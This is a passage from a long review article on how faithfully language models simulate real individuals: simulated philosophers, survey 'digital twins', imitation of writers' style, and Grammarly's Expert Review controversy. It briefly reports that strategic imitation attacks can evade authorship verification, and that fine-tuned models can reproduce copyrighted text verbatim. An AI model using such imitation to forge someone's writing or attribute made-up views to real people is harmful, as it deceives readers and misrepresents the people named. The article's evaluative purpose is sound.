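Setting the temperature to zero makes the stereotyping harder to interpret, because the model then always gives the answer it rates most likely. If its probabilities matched the true figures in the example above, 51% and 25%, it would classify all ancient philosophy specialists, and no other philosophers, as Aristotelians. A true gap of 26 points would become a gap of 100. Some of the exaggeration that Shi and Haupt found could come from this.

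This explanation fits the biology result poorly, because the survey found no significant difference there to exaggerate. A user who asks once gets the stereotyped answer either way. Shi and Haupt leave the effect of temperature to future work. Sampling at a higher temperature would probably restore some variety, but it would assign minority views at random, so a given dissenter would get the right view only by chance.

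About 81% of the possible human answers were missing, because the philosophers had posted views on an average of only 19 questions each. Shi and Haupt assume that people skip questions they haven't thought much about, whatever their view. If people were instead more likely to post strong opinions, the human variance would be too high. North America also accounted for 73.8% of the sample, compared with 50.4% of the full survey, and philosophers who maintain an online profile may not be typical.

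The specialist groups were very small. In the ancient philosophy example, the researchers' own sample showed a gap of only 1.9 points, but that sample had fewer than five specialists, so one person changing their mind would have moved the figure by more than 20 points. The comparison with the full survey is much better evidence, so the case for stereotyping is stronger than the case for the exact variance figures, which depend on the small sample.

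Missing answers also weaken the finding that models misrepresent how philosophers' views relate to each other. Among human philosophers, for example, physicalism about the mind correlates with atheism at about 0.52. Shi and Haupt calculated such correlations for every pair of questions and compared the models' pattern with the human one. Claude matched best, but scored only 0.156 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. However, if the philosophers had skipped questions at random, only about ten would have answered both questions in a typical pair. Correlations from ten people are very noisy, so even an excellent simulation would have scored poorly.

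Shi and Haupt also measured how far the models' answers were from those of the real philosophers. The models did best on whether other people have minds, which almost nobody doubts, with a typical error of 0.114. On arguments for theism the error was 0.452. Judging by the human variances, guessing the human average for every philosopher would have given errors of about 0.04 and 0.41, so the models did worse on both questions despite having the profiles and their knowledge of philosophy. The comparison is rough, and the models didn't have the true average in advance.

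### Training on real answers

Shi and Haupt then tried to improve Llama with preference training. They took 3,434 answers that 226 philosophers gave in an earlier survey from 2009 and paired each with its opposite, marking the philosopher's answer as the favored one.

Afterward, the mismatch between Llama and humans in how many correlations between answers were weak or strong fell by 60%. But this measure doesn't account for which questions are correlated. On specific pairs of questions, agreement with the human pattern rose only from 0.064 to 0.083.

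Meanwhile the answers became less diverse. Their entropy, a measure of how evenly they spread over the options, fell by 8.6%, and the variance per question fell from 0.042 to 0.028. On 15 questions, the model now gave every simulated philosopher the same answer. Answers about whether conscious states are identical to brain states became uniform, but answers about functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do, became much more varied.

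Shi and Haupt suggest several possible causes, including too little data and a training method that teaches one "correct" position. The result could also easily come from the lack of explicit background information in the 2009 answers. Llama could learn from them which views are common among philosophers, but very little about who holds them. A model that can't distinguish the respondents learns to favor the majority's answer for everyone, and at temperature zero it gives only that answer. Training on real people's answers can therefore make a simulation less faithful to individuals when nothing connects the answers to the people. Other researchers have avoided this problem by building simulations from each person's own answers.

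### Close on average

*Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) gives a more favorable picture. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera used GPT-3.5 to simulate 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science who had taken a survey on scientific realism. Realists believe that successful science describes the world as it is, including things we can't perceive, such as electrons. Instrumentalists see theories as tools for prediction. Participants rated their agreement with 30 statements from 0 to 100, and GPT-3.5 rated the same statements in the role of each participant.

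The average simulated rating was close to the average human rating, with a mean gap of 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. Newer models did no better, with gaps of 8.6 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for GPT-5-nano on the physicists. The match for philosophers is less impressive because their prompts stated their position in the debate, while the physicists' prompts gave only their field, years of experience and type of research.

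The individual human and simulated ratings look very different. The humans' standard deviations were larger than the model's by 14.7 points for physicists and 12.2 for philosophers. People's ratings often spread evenly across the scale or clustered at one end, while the simulated ratings formed a bell curve. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera acknowledge that the similarity can be limited for individuals, but they argue that a judge would probably fail to tell the two populations apart because the error bars overlap. However, the human error bars are so wide that they would overlap with almost any moderate answer, and a judge who saw all the ratings could compare the shapes of the two distributions.

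So both studies found too little variety, and an accurate average is consistent with that. But they differ on whether models exaggerate group differences, as Shi and Haupt found. Real physicists were more realist than real philosophers of science by 4.3 points, while the simulated gap was only 2.3. The format may explain this, since a 0-to-100 scale allows middling answers, whereas Shi and Haupt's list of options favors definite ones.

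The simulated respondents were also more consistent, scoring 7.7 points higher than real physicists and 5.0 points higher than real philosophers on a measure of coherence. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera suggest, provocatively, that this might make machines the better philosophers. But the added consistency misrepresents what these people think. Someone who believes in electrons but also calls physics a mere tool for prediction holds both views, and a faithful simulation would preserve the tension between them.

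### Scattered answers from simulated security experts

Simulated answers aren't always uniform. For *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) surveyed six people who work in security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's systems for attacks. They had six models answer as those experts, based on details such as each expert's job and industry, and repeated this ten times at each model's default temperature.

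The models only partly repeated their own answers from one run to the next. They rarely agreed with one another, and just as rarely with the experts. The researchers describe the answers as largely independent and noisy, but in the abstract and conclusion they report reduced variance and homogenized opinions, which seems to contradict that description.

Those descriptions fit other parts of the study better. When the researchers asked for percentages across a whole population of security staff, each model gave nearly the same figures every time, and the figures did not follow changes in real industry surveys between 2017 and 2025. Many of the individual answers also sounded to the researchers like generic best practice. The individual results are weak evidence because there were only six experts, who disagreed considerably among themselves. But they do show that a model can give six experts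 six different sets of answers and still get most of them wrong.

### What models answer for themselves

A short profile leaves many questions open, and a model could fill the gaps with whatever it would say by default. David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, gave the PhilPapers questions to a range of models to see how they answer for themselves. The university's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that the models often agreed with each other even where philosophers tend to disagree. The agreement surprised Freeborn because companies market models such as Claude and Grok so differently.

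*LLMs views on philosophy 2026* (2026) describes a similar test with five runs per model. In every run, every model accepted that some knowledge is independent of experience, which 73% of philosophers believe. No model would push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley and save five people, though 22% of philosophers would. The strongest models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, also agreed about Newcomb's problem. In this puzzle, you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing a small sum. A reliable predictor has put a fortune in the closed box only if it predicted you would take that box alone. Both models always took only the closed box, while 39% of philosophers would take both boxes and 31% would take only the closed one.

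Freeborn is cautious about calling such answers beliefs, because models often play a role and may change their answers when pressed in conversation. Some prompts openly invite role-play. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, an earlier trial with five models, asked each model how it would answer "if you had opinions".

These tests didn't use profiles, so they can't show that default answers caused the uniformity among the 277 simulated philosophers. A generic baseline could show this by revealing how many of them were given the model's own answer, but Shi and Haupt don't report one.

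## Digital twins of survey respondents

The CVs in Shi and Haupt's study contain little information about what a philosopher believes, so the obvious remedy is to give the model much more. A digital twin is a model that answers new questions in the role of one real person, usually with a long record of that person's earlier answers in its prompt. Companies already sell panels of simulated respondents, so it matters whether a few hundred earlier answers can shift a model's responses from its defaults toward what the person would say.

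The broadest test, led from Columbia University, is *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). It drew on a panel of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Nineteen new studies recruited a total of 1,784 people from this panel and measured 164 preregistered outcomes, such as how willing people were to share a particular article or how likely they were to apply for a particular job. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions once for each participant, with that person's full record from the panel in the prompt.

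### Accuracy and correlation

The researchers compared each twin with its human in two ways. Accuracy measures how close the two answers are:

accuracy = 1 − |human's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale

If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and their twin answers 6, the answers differ by 1 point out of a possible 6, so the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.833. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers to a question also have twins that gave higher answers. It is 1 if the twins' answers rise exactly in line with the people's and 0 if there is no such relation.

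| What the model had about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing (the generic baseline) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Twins given the whole record had an accuracy of 0.748, only 0.014 above the generic baseline. That gain is less than a tenth of a point on a 1–7 scale, and the lead of 0.002 over twins given only demographic facts could easily be chance. Uninformed guesses can score well on this measure because no guess can miss by more than the width of the scale. If people's answers were spread evenly from 1 to 7, someone who always answered 4 would score 0.714. An earlier test of twins from the same panel reported that they were 88% as accurate as people repeating their own answers, but as Peng and colleagues point out, that test didn't compare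 them with demographics-only twins.

The correlation rose much more in relative terms, from 0.080 to 0.197. (The baseline is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, so the model's answers varied too.) The researchers explain how this can happen while accuracy hardly moves with an example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins that have only the demographics might answer 3 for both. With the full records, they might answer 3 and 5. Each twin is 1 point off either way, so accuracy stays at 0.833, but the second pair puts the two people in the right order. An error that all the twins share lowers accuracy but not correlation. In the actual data on this question, correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555 and accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

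Position fidelity depends on both accuracy and correct ranking. Twins can rank people correctly and still report the wrong answers for them, but they can also score well on accuracy by making safe guesses near the middle. A correlation of 0.197 is weak, since the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variance in people's answers.

### The five distortions

Peng and colleagues call their first distortion insufficient individuation, meaning the twins differ too little from one another and from the model's default. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were closer to the generic baseline (0.175 of the scale away on average) than to the people they represented (0.252). The researchers also found stereotyping, because twins with full records were even closer to twins given only demographics (0.132).

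Shrinkage makes these distances weaker evidence than they seem. At a correlation of 0.2, the best guesses should vary only a fifth as much as the people's answers, and they would be closer to a default than to those answers.

To find out how much the records could predict, the researchers trained a conventional machine-learning model on other participants' answers to each new question. Even with 650 people to learn from, its correlation stayed below 0.29, and using the full records made it only marginally more accurate than using demographics alone. The twins matched the correlation this model reached after training on about 180 people, even though they saw no answers to the new questions. Much of the twins' shortfall therefore comes from the limits of the records. On this evidence, staying close to the demographic guess was often reasonable, but a twin that does so misses much of how a person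 differs from their group.

Caution is a less plausible explanation for the other three distortions. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views, which the researchers call representation bias. The twins' answers also showed ideological biases. Compared with the answers of their human counterparts, they more often described people as fair and trustworthy, and they showed more acceptance of hiring by algorithm and less concern about targeted advertising.

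The fifth distortion is hyper-rationality, in which the twins knew and reasoned too much. They tended to answer factual questions perfectly when their humans didn't. The default effect is the tendency to stay with a preselected option. The twins didn't show it in a newly designed experiment, but they showed it strongly in a famous published one. The researchers suspect that the model had learned the famous result from its training data. If so, a twin can reproduce human irrationality without reflecting anything about its own human.

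A better model doesn't obviously fix this. The researchers also tried other models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the panel's data, but the highest correlation of any setup, 0.232, came from the original GPT-4.1 with its temperature set to zero.

### What 85% means

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, had reported much more encouraging results. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans by voice for two hours each, asking for their life stories and their views on current issues. GPT-4o then received a person's full transcript and answered questions as that person from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behavior. These digital twins chose the same option as the person they simulated 68.85% of the time.

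The participants took the survey again two weeks later and repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. The twins got roughly 69% of answers right, and dividing that by 81.25% gives the study's headline result of 85%. The division is fair in principle, because nobody can expect a twin to predict answers that the person gives almost at random. But it can overstate the twin's accuracy. Suppose someone has a settled answer to a yes-or-no question but accidentally gives the other one 10% of the time. Two rounds of answers would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a twin that always gave the settled answer would match either round 90% of the time. The twin would score about 110%, so a score of 100% on this measure doesn't mean perfect fidelity.

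Demographics-only twins scored 71% on the same measure, so the interview added 14 points, a much larger gain than the mega-study found.

The study's correlations need more care, because Park and colleagues calculated them across questions for each person, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across people for each question. For example, the participants played five economic games, such as dividing money with a stranger, and people tend to hand over more in some games than in others. A twin that matches this pattern can get a high correlation across the five games even if every twin gives the same five answers. The correlation across people within a single game would then be zero.

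In November 2026 Park and colleagues released a revision under a new title, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. It replaces GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 and reports correlations both across questions and across people. For the games, the interview twins scored 0.48 across questions but 0.11 across people. The demographics-only twins did better across questions (0.56) but barely predicted who was more generous (0.04). For personality traits, the interview twins scored 0.83 across questions and 0.56 across people. The correlation across people is the one to compare with the mega-study's 0.197, and it is still much higher.

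### Beating the generic baseline

The revision also tests twins given both the interview and the person's other survey answers, except the answer being predicted. These combined twins matched their humans on 72.8% of the General Social Survey questions. Demographics-only twins matched on 60.4%, and the humans matched their own answers on 79.5% when asked again. The combined twins' score is about 92% of the humans' score.

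On 132 of the questions, predicting the sample's most common answer for every participant was right 57.2% of the time, or about 73% of people's own consistency. A twin therefore has to score well above 73% on this scale before its score is much evidence that it captures the individual.

The combined twins passed a more direct test, in which Park and colleagues compared the answers of 200 participants' twins with those of the generic baseline. The demographics-only twins agreed with the generic answers 75% of the time and with their humans only 61% of the time, which repeats the mega-study's finding. The combined twins agreed with the generic answers 64% of the time and with their humans 73% of the time. When they departed from the generic answer, they matched the person 67% of the time. They also agreed with the person 3.6 percentage points more often than with the demographics-only prediction.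 Interview-only twins still agreed more often with the demographics-only prediction than with the person, by about the same margin.

An open model, Qwen3.5-27B, did better still, reaching 75.2% after the researchers fine-tuned it on other participants' interviews and survey answers. The same training with only demographic information reached 62.2%, so almost all of the advantage came from what the individuals had said. But unlike a prompted twin, this model needed hundreds of other people's answers to the questions it was predicting. It also predicted the same answer for nearly everyone in the economic games.

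Peng and colleagues objected that nobody outside the original project could tell how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. The revision addresses this by removing 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. Even so, the interviews stated the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. A faithful twin should repeat what its human said, but this overlap makes the results weaker evidence of how well twins answer questions on subjects the person never discussed. Three of the researchers also have a commercial interest, having co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behavior, after they designed the study and collected the data.

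More information reduced most of the distortions but didn't remove them. Attitudes had an average correlation with political ideology of 0.26 in the real sample, 0.57 in the demographics-only twins and 0.38 in the combined twins, so even the combined twins were more ideologically consistent than the real respondents. The combined twins also exaggerated the effects of five psychology experiments by a median factor of 4.9, down from 8.2. The added information didn't improve predictions of respondents' choices in the economic games, and no prompted twin predicted those choices more closely than guessing the average for everyone.

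### Which questions the information helps with

In another 2026 study, *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann built digital twins that beat the generic baseline, using existing data from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has surveyed households since 1984. They built twins of 500 people from up to 766 answers each and tested them on 183 other questions from the survey. With no personal information, Qwen 3 had an accuracy of about 0.65. Demographic facts raised that by 4.2 percentage points, and the full record raised it by 10.8 points, compared with 1.4 points in the mega-study. The best accuracy from any model was 0.788, and the best correlation across people was 0.590, three times the mega-study's figure.

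The type of question probably explains much of this. Kinzinger and Hartmann split one survey at random, so the twins were given answers on the same subjects they were tested on. Many of those subjects were facts about a person's life, such as housing, employment and migration. Only about seven of the 183 test questions (3.8%) concerned attitudes, values and personality. Someone's other answers about their housing may well reveal whether they rent, but their answers to a personality test reveal much less about whether they would share a particular news article.

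Kinzinger and Hartmann also sorted the questions by how well the generic baseline did on them. On the easiest third, the twins were 88% to 91% accurate at every level of information. Using the full record instead of demographics raised their accuracy by 2.2 points on those questions and by 8.6 points on the hardest third. An average over all the questions would not show that difference.

At full depth, giving the models the raw answers instead of a written summary also raised accuracy, by up to 9.8 points. For example, when asked whether she gets annoyed if others take attention away from her, one woman chose the lowest of six options, "Does not apply at all". The summary included only that she doesn't get annoyed, not how strongly she had answered. But when Park and colleagues replaced their interviews with bullet-point summaries, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

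Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, give more direct evidence that relevance matters. On a personality questionnaire, twins given only the respondents' answers most relevant to personality did nearly as well as twins given the entire record, while twins given only demographics did much worse. Even with full records, the twins' answers were not related to one another in the same way as humans' answers. Before comparing two groups' scores on a questionnaire, psychologists check for metric invariance, which means that each item is linked to the underlying trait equally strongly in both groups. No comparison between humans and twins in this test met that standard. More than half of the items differed significantly, often because the link was stronger among the twins, much as Pizzochero and Dellaferrera's simulated physicists were too coherent.

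Zhang and Ma also found hyper-rationality in newer models. Three models gave the correct number of African countries, 54, in at least 92% of their answers, even after being shown a number meant to bias the guess. Roughly 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine in a scenario where it carries a small risk of its own, but only 0.2% to 9.4% of the twins did, depending on the model. A person who would refuse is therefore very likely to have a twin that accepts, which would be a serious error in a system predicting a patient's choices.

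After the twins answered, the researchers adjusted the answers to match the human distribution, but this made the correlations with individual people worse.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, illustrate how little a matching distribution can reveal about individuals. Suppose a set of twins reproduces the human average, the spread of answers and the effect of an experiment. Randomly shuffling the twins' answers among the people in each experimental group would leave all three results unchanged, but the answers would no longer contain any information about the individuals.

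Wang and colleagues reconstructed 12 behavioral studies with twins from the panel used in the mega-study and found that the twins could reproduce average effects but revealed little about who differed from the average. They then chose a more favorable case, a study of how Democrats and Republicans think the other side sees them, where a person's party is obviously relevant. Newer models and richer information improved some of the results but didn't reliably reduce the number of real people researchers would need to survey.

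## Imitating a writer by name or by sample

Digital twins mostly choose answers from a list, so they don't need to sound like the people they represent. Other systems have to write as a particular person, using either a sample of that person's prose or, if the person is famous, what the model already knows about them. How well these systems imitate a writer's style depends heavily on whether developers put the writer's work in the prompt or fine-tune the model on it.

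### A hundred Amazon reviewers

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested how well prompted models imitate ordinary people. They gave each of six models three product reviews by the same Amazon customer, about 2,100 words in all, and asked for a review of a different kind of product. A simple prompt told the model only to learn the writing style. A longer one mentioned sentence rhythm, vocabulary, level of detail and tone, and forbade copying sentences or phrases. The researchers kept both prompts basic to find out what a scammer with no technical skill could do. With 100 customers, two sets of samples and two prompts, each model wrote 400 reviews.

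To score the imitations, the researchers needed a measure of whether two texts have the same author. They used an embedding model built for this purpose from the posts of Reddit users, which tends to give texts by the same writer vectors (lists of numbers) that point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two vectors a and b is

1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

This distance is 0 when the vectors point the same way and grows as the angle between them widens. Two reviews by the same Amazon customer were 0.197 apart on average, compared with 0.371 for two by different customers. The cutoff that best separated same-author from different-author pairs was 0.2648, so an imitation counted as a success if it was closer than that to the reviews it imitated. A random same-author pair is closer than a random different-author pair about 96% of the time.

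The researchers also chose reviewers who should have been easy to imitate. From 2,144 reviewers, they took the 100 whose reviews were most alike, with an average distance of only 0.131. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 still never got under the cutoff, while Grok 4.1 Fast did so 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 2.5%. Only Gemini 3 Pro had much success, at 32.5%.

The reviews from the four weakest models had average distances between 0.45 and 0.53, depending on the prompt, which is farther from the target than a random stranger's review would be. The models were writing in styles of their own. A simple classifier trained on the frequencies of words and word pairs correctly identified the source of a review, either a human or one of the six models, about 87% of the time. Contractions such as "I've" and "don't" were among the best clues. Some of the distance may come from failing to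 sound like any Amazon customer, rather than from failing to imitate a particular one. The longer prompt barely helped most models, and it made Grok considerably worse.

Zeng and Nini found something similar in an earlier test, *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026). They tried several prompts on GPT-4o, including one the model had written for itself, and established authorship checks still detected the imitations. But Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 study in which more strategic attacks with open models evaded such checks up to 78% of the time. So low-effort prompting fails, but a determined forger could probably do much better.

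### How the best imitator did it

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. Gupta and Ishihara counted sentences in the generated reviews that exactly matched sentences in the samples. With the simple prompt, Gemini had 743 matches, between three and four for each review it wrote. With the prompt that forbade copying, it still had 690. Claude had 11 matches with the simple prompt and 17 with the other, and GPT-5.2 had 2 and 3.

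People naturally reuse their favorite phrases. When the researchers split each reviewer's six reviews into two halves, they found 58 exact matches between the halves across the whole group. Most of the other models repeated the reviewers' wording less than the reviewers repeated themselves, so they didn't reproduce a real feature of these people's writing. The fine-tuned Dennett model relied on stock phrases more than Dennett did. The researchers recommend checking for overlap as well as measuring distance, because a distance score doesn't distinguish a good imitation from text pieced together from the writer's own phrases.

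The copying also shows that a model can misstate someone's view while using their exact words. One reviewer had complained that "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part". In the generated version, this became a complaint about "the developers" of something else. Another copied line, "happy with this purchase I would buy this again", came from the reviewer's praise of a different product. Every model had to invent an opinion, though, because the task was to review something the samples didn't cover. The study didn't test whether the reviewer would have liked the product.

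Reviewers with more consistent writing were easier to imitate. The rank correlation between how scattered a person's reviews were and how far the imitation was from those reviews was 0.66 for Gemini and about 0.5 for Claude. The measure itself may produce part of this correlation, because any text is farther on average from a scattered set than from a tight one pointing in the same direction. Having an unusual style made no reliable difference, which is a little surprising given how often models lose unusual opinions. One possible reason is that most of the imitations were so far from every reviewer that writing like the others didn't make a person easier to imitate.

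### Training on a writer's complete works

The most convincing imitations so far come from fine-tuning. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) and *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) report an experiment that compared AI with 28 trained writers, nearly all from leading American master's programs in creative writing. Both imitated 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood, Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The instructions for each author contained 20 excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of a real passage, and asked for up to 450 words with the same content in the author's voice. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers.

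The researchers then bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, as e-books and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one. They trained each copy to turn these descriptions back into the author's text. They left the passages they planned to use in the test out of the training data.

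The same 28 writers were the expert judges, but none judged their own work. They compared a human excerpt with an AI excerpt without knowing which was which. They saw only the two excerpts when judging quality, but also saw the author's original passage when judging style. In the 2026 study, 131 college-educated lay judges made the same comparisons. Three experts and five lay judges looked at each pair, and the majority decided. The table shows how often the judges preferred the AI excerpt.

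| Judges | Question | AI with a prompt only | AI after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Closer to the author's style | 28.0% | 81.1% |
| Experts | Better written | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| Lay judges | Closer to the author's style | 47.3% | 80.0% |
| Lay judges | Better written | 56.0% | 68.9% |

Majority voting makes these preferences look stronger than any one judge's. The 2025 study analyzes individual judgments, including those of 516 lay readers, and estimates that an expert would choose the fine-tuned AI's style 74% of the time. It reports this as an odds ratio of 8.16, which is easy to misread as odds of eight to one. A 74% probability gives odds of 0.74 / 0.26, or about 2.8 to 1, for the AI excerpt. The odds for the human excerpt are the inverse, about 0.35, and dividing 2.8 by 0.35 gives roughly 8. Odds of nearly three to one are still remarkable against professional writers.

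The two columns are not perfectly comparable, because the prompted results cover 50 authors and three models, while the fine-tuned results cover 30 authors and one model, which wrote a single excerpt per author. On style, readers chose the fine-tuned model more than half the time for 29 of the 30 authors, so its advantage didn't come from a few authors who were easy to imitate. The advantage also didn't depend on how much an author had published. The median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words was $81.

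Fine-tuning seems to work partly by removing the model's own habits. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the experts tended to reject the excerpts the detector flagged, and the density of clichés explained some of that. After fine-tuning, this link largely disappeared. Similarly, the Amazon reviewers' writing samples did little to change most models' default prose. Here too, giving a model twenty excerpts and an expert description of the style wasn't enough to satisfy the experts.

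Copying doesn't appear to explain the result, since the AI excerpts overlapped very little with the original passages. But copying remains a risk of the method. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) shows that models fine-tuned on authors' books can reproduce long passages word for word.

The experts' verdicts deserve more weight than those of the lay judges, who rarely agreed with one another and often rewarded prose for being easy to follow. One lay judge complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "unbearably long", although Wallace was famous for long sentences. For authors read in translation, such as Han Kang, the style being imitated is itself a blend of the author's and the translator's. The researchers used one translator's versions throughout, so the model presumably learned some of that translator's voice.

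### What the novelists' models weren't asked

None of this tests position fidelity, because the instructions supplied the content. One prompt asked for a passage from Ottessa Moshfegh's novel *My Year of Rest and Relaxation*, in which the narrator repeatedly watches footage of a woman leaping from the North Tower on September 11. The prompt's summary specified that the narrator feels an unsettling admiration for the woman's beauty and courage, as well as grief. That attitude is the most distinctive thing in the passage, and every competitor was given it, so a model that knew nothing about how Moshfegh sees the world could still have won on the quality of its prose.

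The training had the same limitation. Each example paired a description of the content with the author's wording, which mainly taught the model how the author would phrase something and did little to teach it what the author would choose to say. DigiDan, which had to supply its own answers, often sounded like Dennett while getting his views wrong. This suggests a model can win contests like this one and still be unreliable about an author's opinions.

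Essays would be a better place than fiction to look for those opinions, since Moshfegh needn't share her narrator's. Roxane Gay and Zadie Smith, who were both among the 30 authors, write essays. Researchers could hold back an essay from training, give the fine-tuned model only the question it addresses, and compare the model's conclusion with the author's. They could put the same question to the original GPT-4o as a generic baseline. If the fine-tuned model moved toward the author's conclusion only when that conclusion was also the popular one, it would have learned very little about her views from the books.

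### Advice under real names

In August 2025, Superhuman added a feature called Expert Review for paying customers of Grammarly, its writing assistant, which has a claimed 40 million daily users. The feature commented on customers' drafts under the names of real people, including the novelist Stephen King, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the late astronomer Carl Sagan and many journalists and academics. Superhuman sold the feature on these names, with almost no attention to style, and hadn't asked the living people for permission to use them.

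The journalist Julia Angwin's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) describes what a Grammarly user saw after uploading a draft. Grammarly displayed messages that it was "finding experts to review your piece" and then "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin". Short comments under her name, such as "Sharpen the opening" and "Lead with personal stake", appeared beside the text. Clicking a comment opened a longer suggestion and a note that it was "inspired" by her. Another button inserted an example into the draft. Users couldn't pick a reviewer but could narrow the suggestions by topic.

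Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* (2026) quotes Shishir Mehrotra, Superhuman's chief executive, explaining that the Grammarly feature drew on public information from other companies' language models to produce suggestions inspired by people's published work. His explanation doesn't mention training a model on any individual. The feature sounds much more like persona prompting, with the draft's subject determining which names came up.

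Even a model that knew these people's books well would have struggled to edit as they do, because a published book shows how its author writes but contains little about what the author would tell someone else to change. In *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, Casey Newton describes pasting in a colleague's draft about a protest at OpenAI. Under the name of John Carreyrou, who exposed the fraud at the blood-testing company Theranos, the tool suggested opening with sensory imagery, such as a chant echoing off glass towers, and cited the vivid details in Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood*. It used the style of his book to predict what he would recommend for a short news report.

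Newton found the advice bland, which makes it a good example of a consensus composite. Many writing teachers would give the same advice, and Carreyrou might well agree with it. But a customer who reads his name beside a comment expects to learn something that other editors wouldn't have said. Kara Swisher, a technology journalist, has often given Newton real suggestions. The advice under her name was to insert a digression, which he thought was nothing like her blunt and funny comments. When he showed it to her, she told the company "you suck" and didn't discuss the suggestion's merits.

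Angwin had a more serious complaint. Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly* reports that one suggestion in her name was to add an anecdote about a fictional person. Following that advice would be deception for an investigative reporter, and she said it could end her career. The advice may be reasonable for some kinds of writing, but it contradicts a rule that she and other reporters work by. According to LegalReader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over "Expert Review" AI Feature* (2026), she also told an interviewer that edits attributed to her made sentences worse and more complex. She called the product "a deepfake of my mind" in an essay excerpted in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*.

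Others said much the same. *Grammarly expert review ai saga*, an account from The Verge, quotes one of the people named as saying, "It's not something I would ever say." The feature linked to sources, which should have let users check a suggestion against the person's work, but the account says the links were often broken or led to pages with nothing about editing. According to The Decoder, some went to spam sites. This is an unusual failure of attribution because the tool named a source for every comment even though the source didn't contain it.

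These reports are limited evidence about accuracy because they cover only a handful of suggestions, and the people judging them were already angry about the use of their names. Angwin can still tell whether she would advise a reporter to make someone up. A better test of accuracy would mix the generated comments with ones that Angwin or Swisher had made on the same draft and ask colleagues to sort them. Another easy test would be to request comments on one draft under ten different names and see whether the advice changed.

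### The company's defense and Angwin's suit

Superhuman first argued that it had never claimed the experts took part. It said on a support page that references to them were "for informational purposes only" and implied no affiliation or endorsement. After The Verge and other outlets reported on the feature in early March 2026, the company offered to remove anyone who emailed to object. That put the burden on people who might not know the feature existed, and on the heirs of those who had died.

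The philosopher John Kaag called the defense "garbage" in Times Higher Education, arguing that the company had used scholars' names to make its feedback seem more credible. Kaag has his own chatbot with a company called Rebind. He recorded 30 hours of commentary on Henry David Thoreau's *Walden*, and the chatbot uses his words verbatim in conversations with readers. It can presumably say less on topics he didn't cover, but readers get comments he really made. Newton worried that Expert Review differed less from ordinary chatbots than he would like, since anyone could ask ChatGPT to edit a draft the way he would. He thought Grammarly's version was worse because the company had chosen the names and charged for them.

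On March 11, Mehrotra announced that Superhuman was disabling Expert Review. He acknowledged "valid critical feedback" from experts who thought it misrepresented their voices, and he apologized. He also said that very few people had used the feature and that the company was redesigning it. Angwin filed her suit in federal court in New York the same day, as a proposed class action on behalf of everyone in the United States whose name Expert Review had used without consent. Mehrotra said that the claims were without merit and that the company would fight them.

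The suit relies on the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their names and likenesses. New York has had such a law since 1903, and the complaint also invokes California's. Under these laws the main questions are whether Superhuman used the names for trade and whether it had permission. A court could therefore rule for Angwin without deciding whether any of the comments resembled hers, although the complaint does allege that she might disagree with the advice and that users who followed it could blame her for a bad grade or a poor performance review. Even a perfect imitation could be unlawful without consent, and a company that got everyone's permission could go on selling bland advice under their names.

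Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists the case under Judge John G. Koeltl. No ruling has been reported on whether the class action can go ahead or whether the "inspired by" wording protects the company, so the claims are apparently still undecided.

### Refusing to imitate

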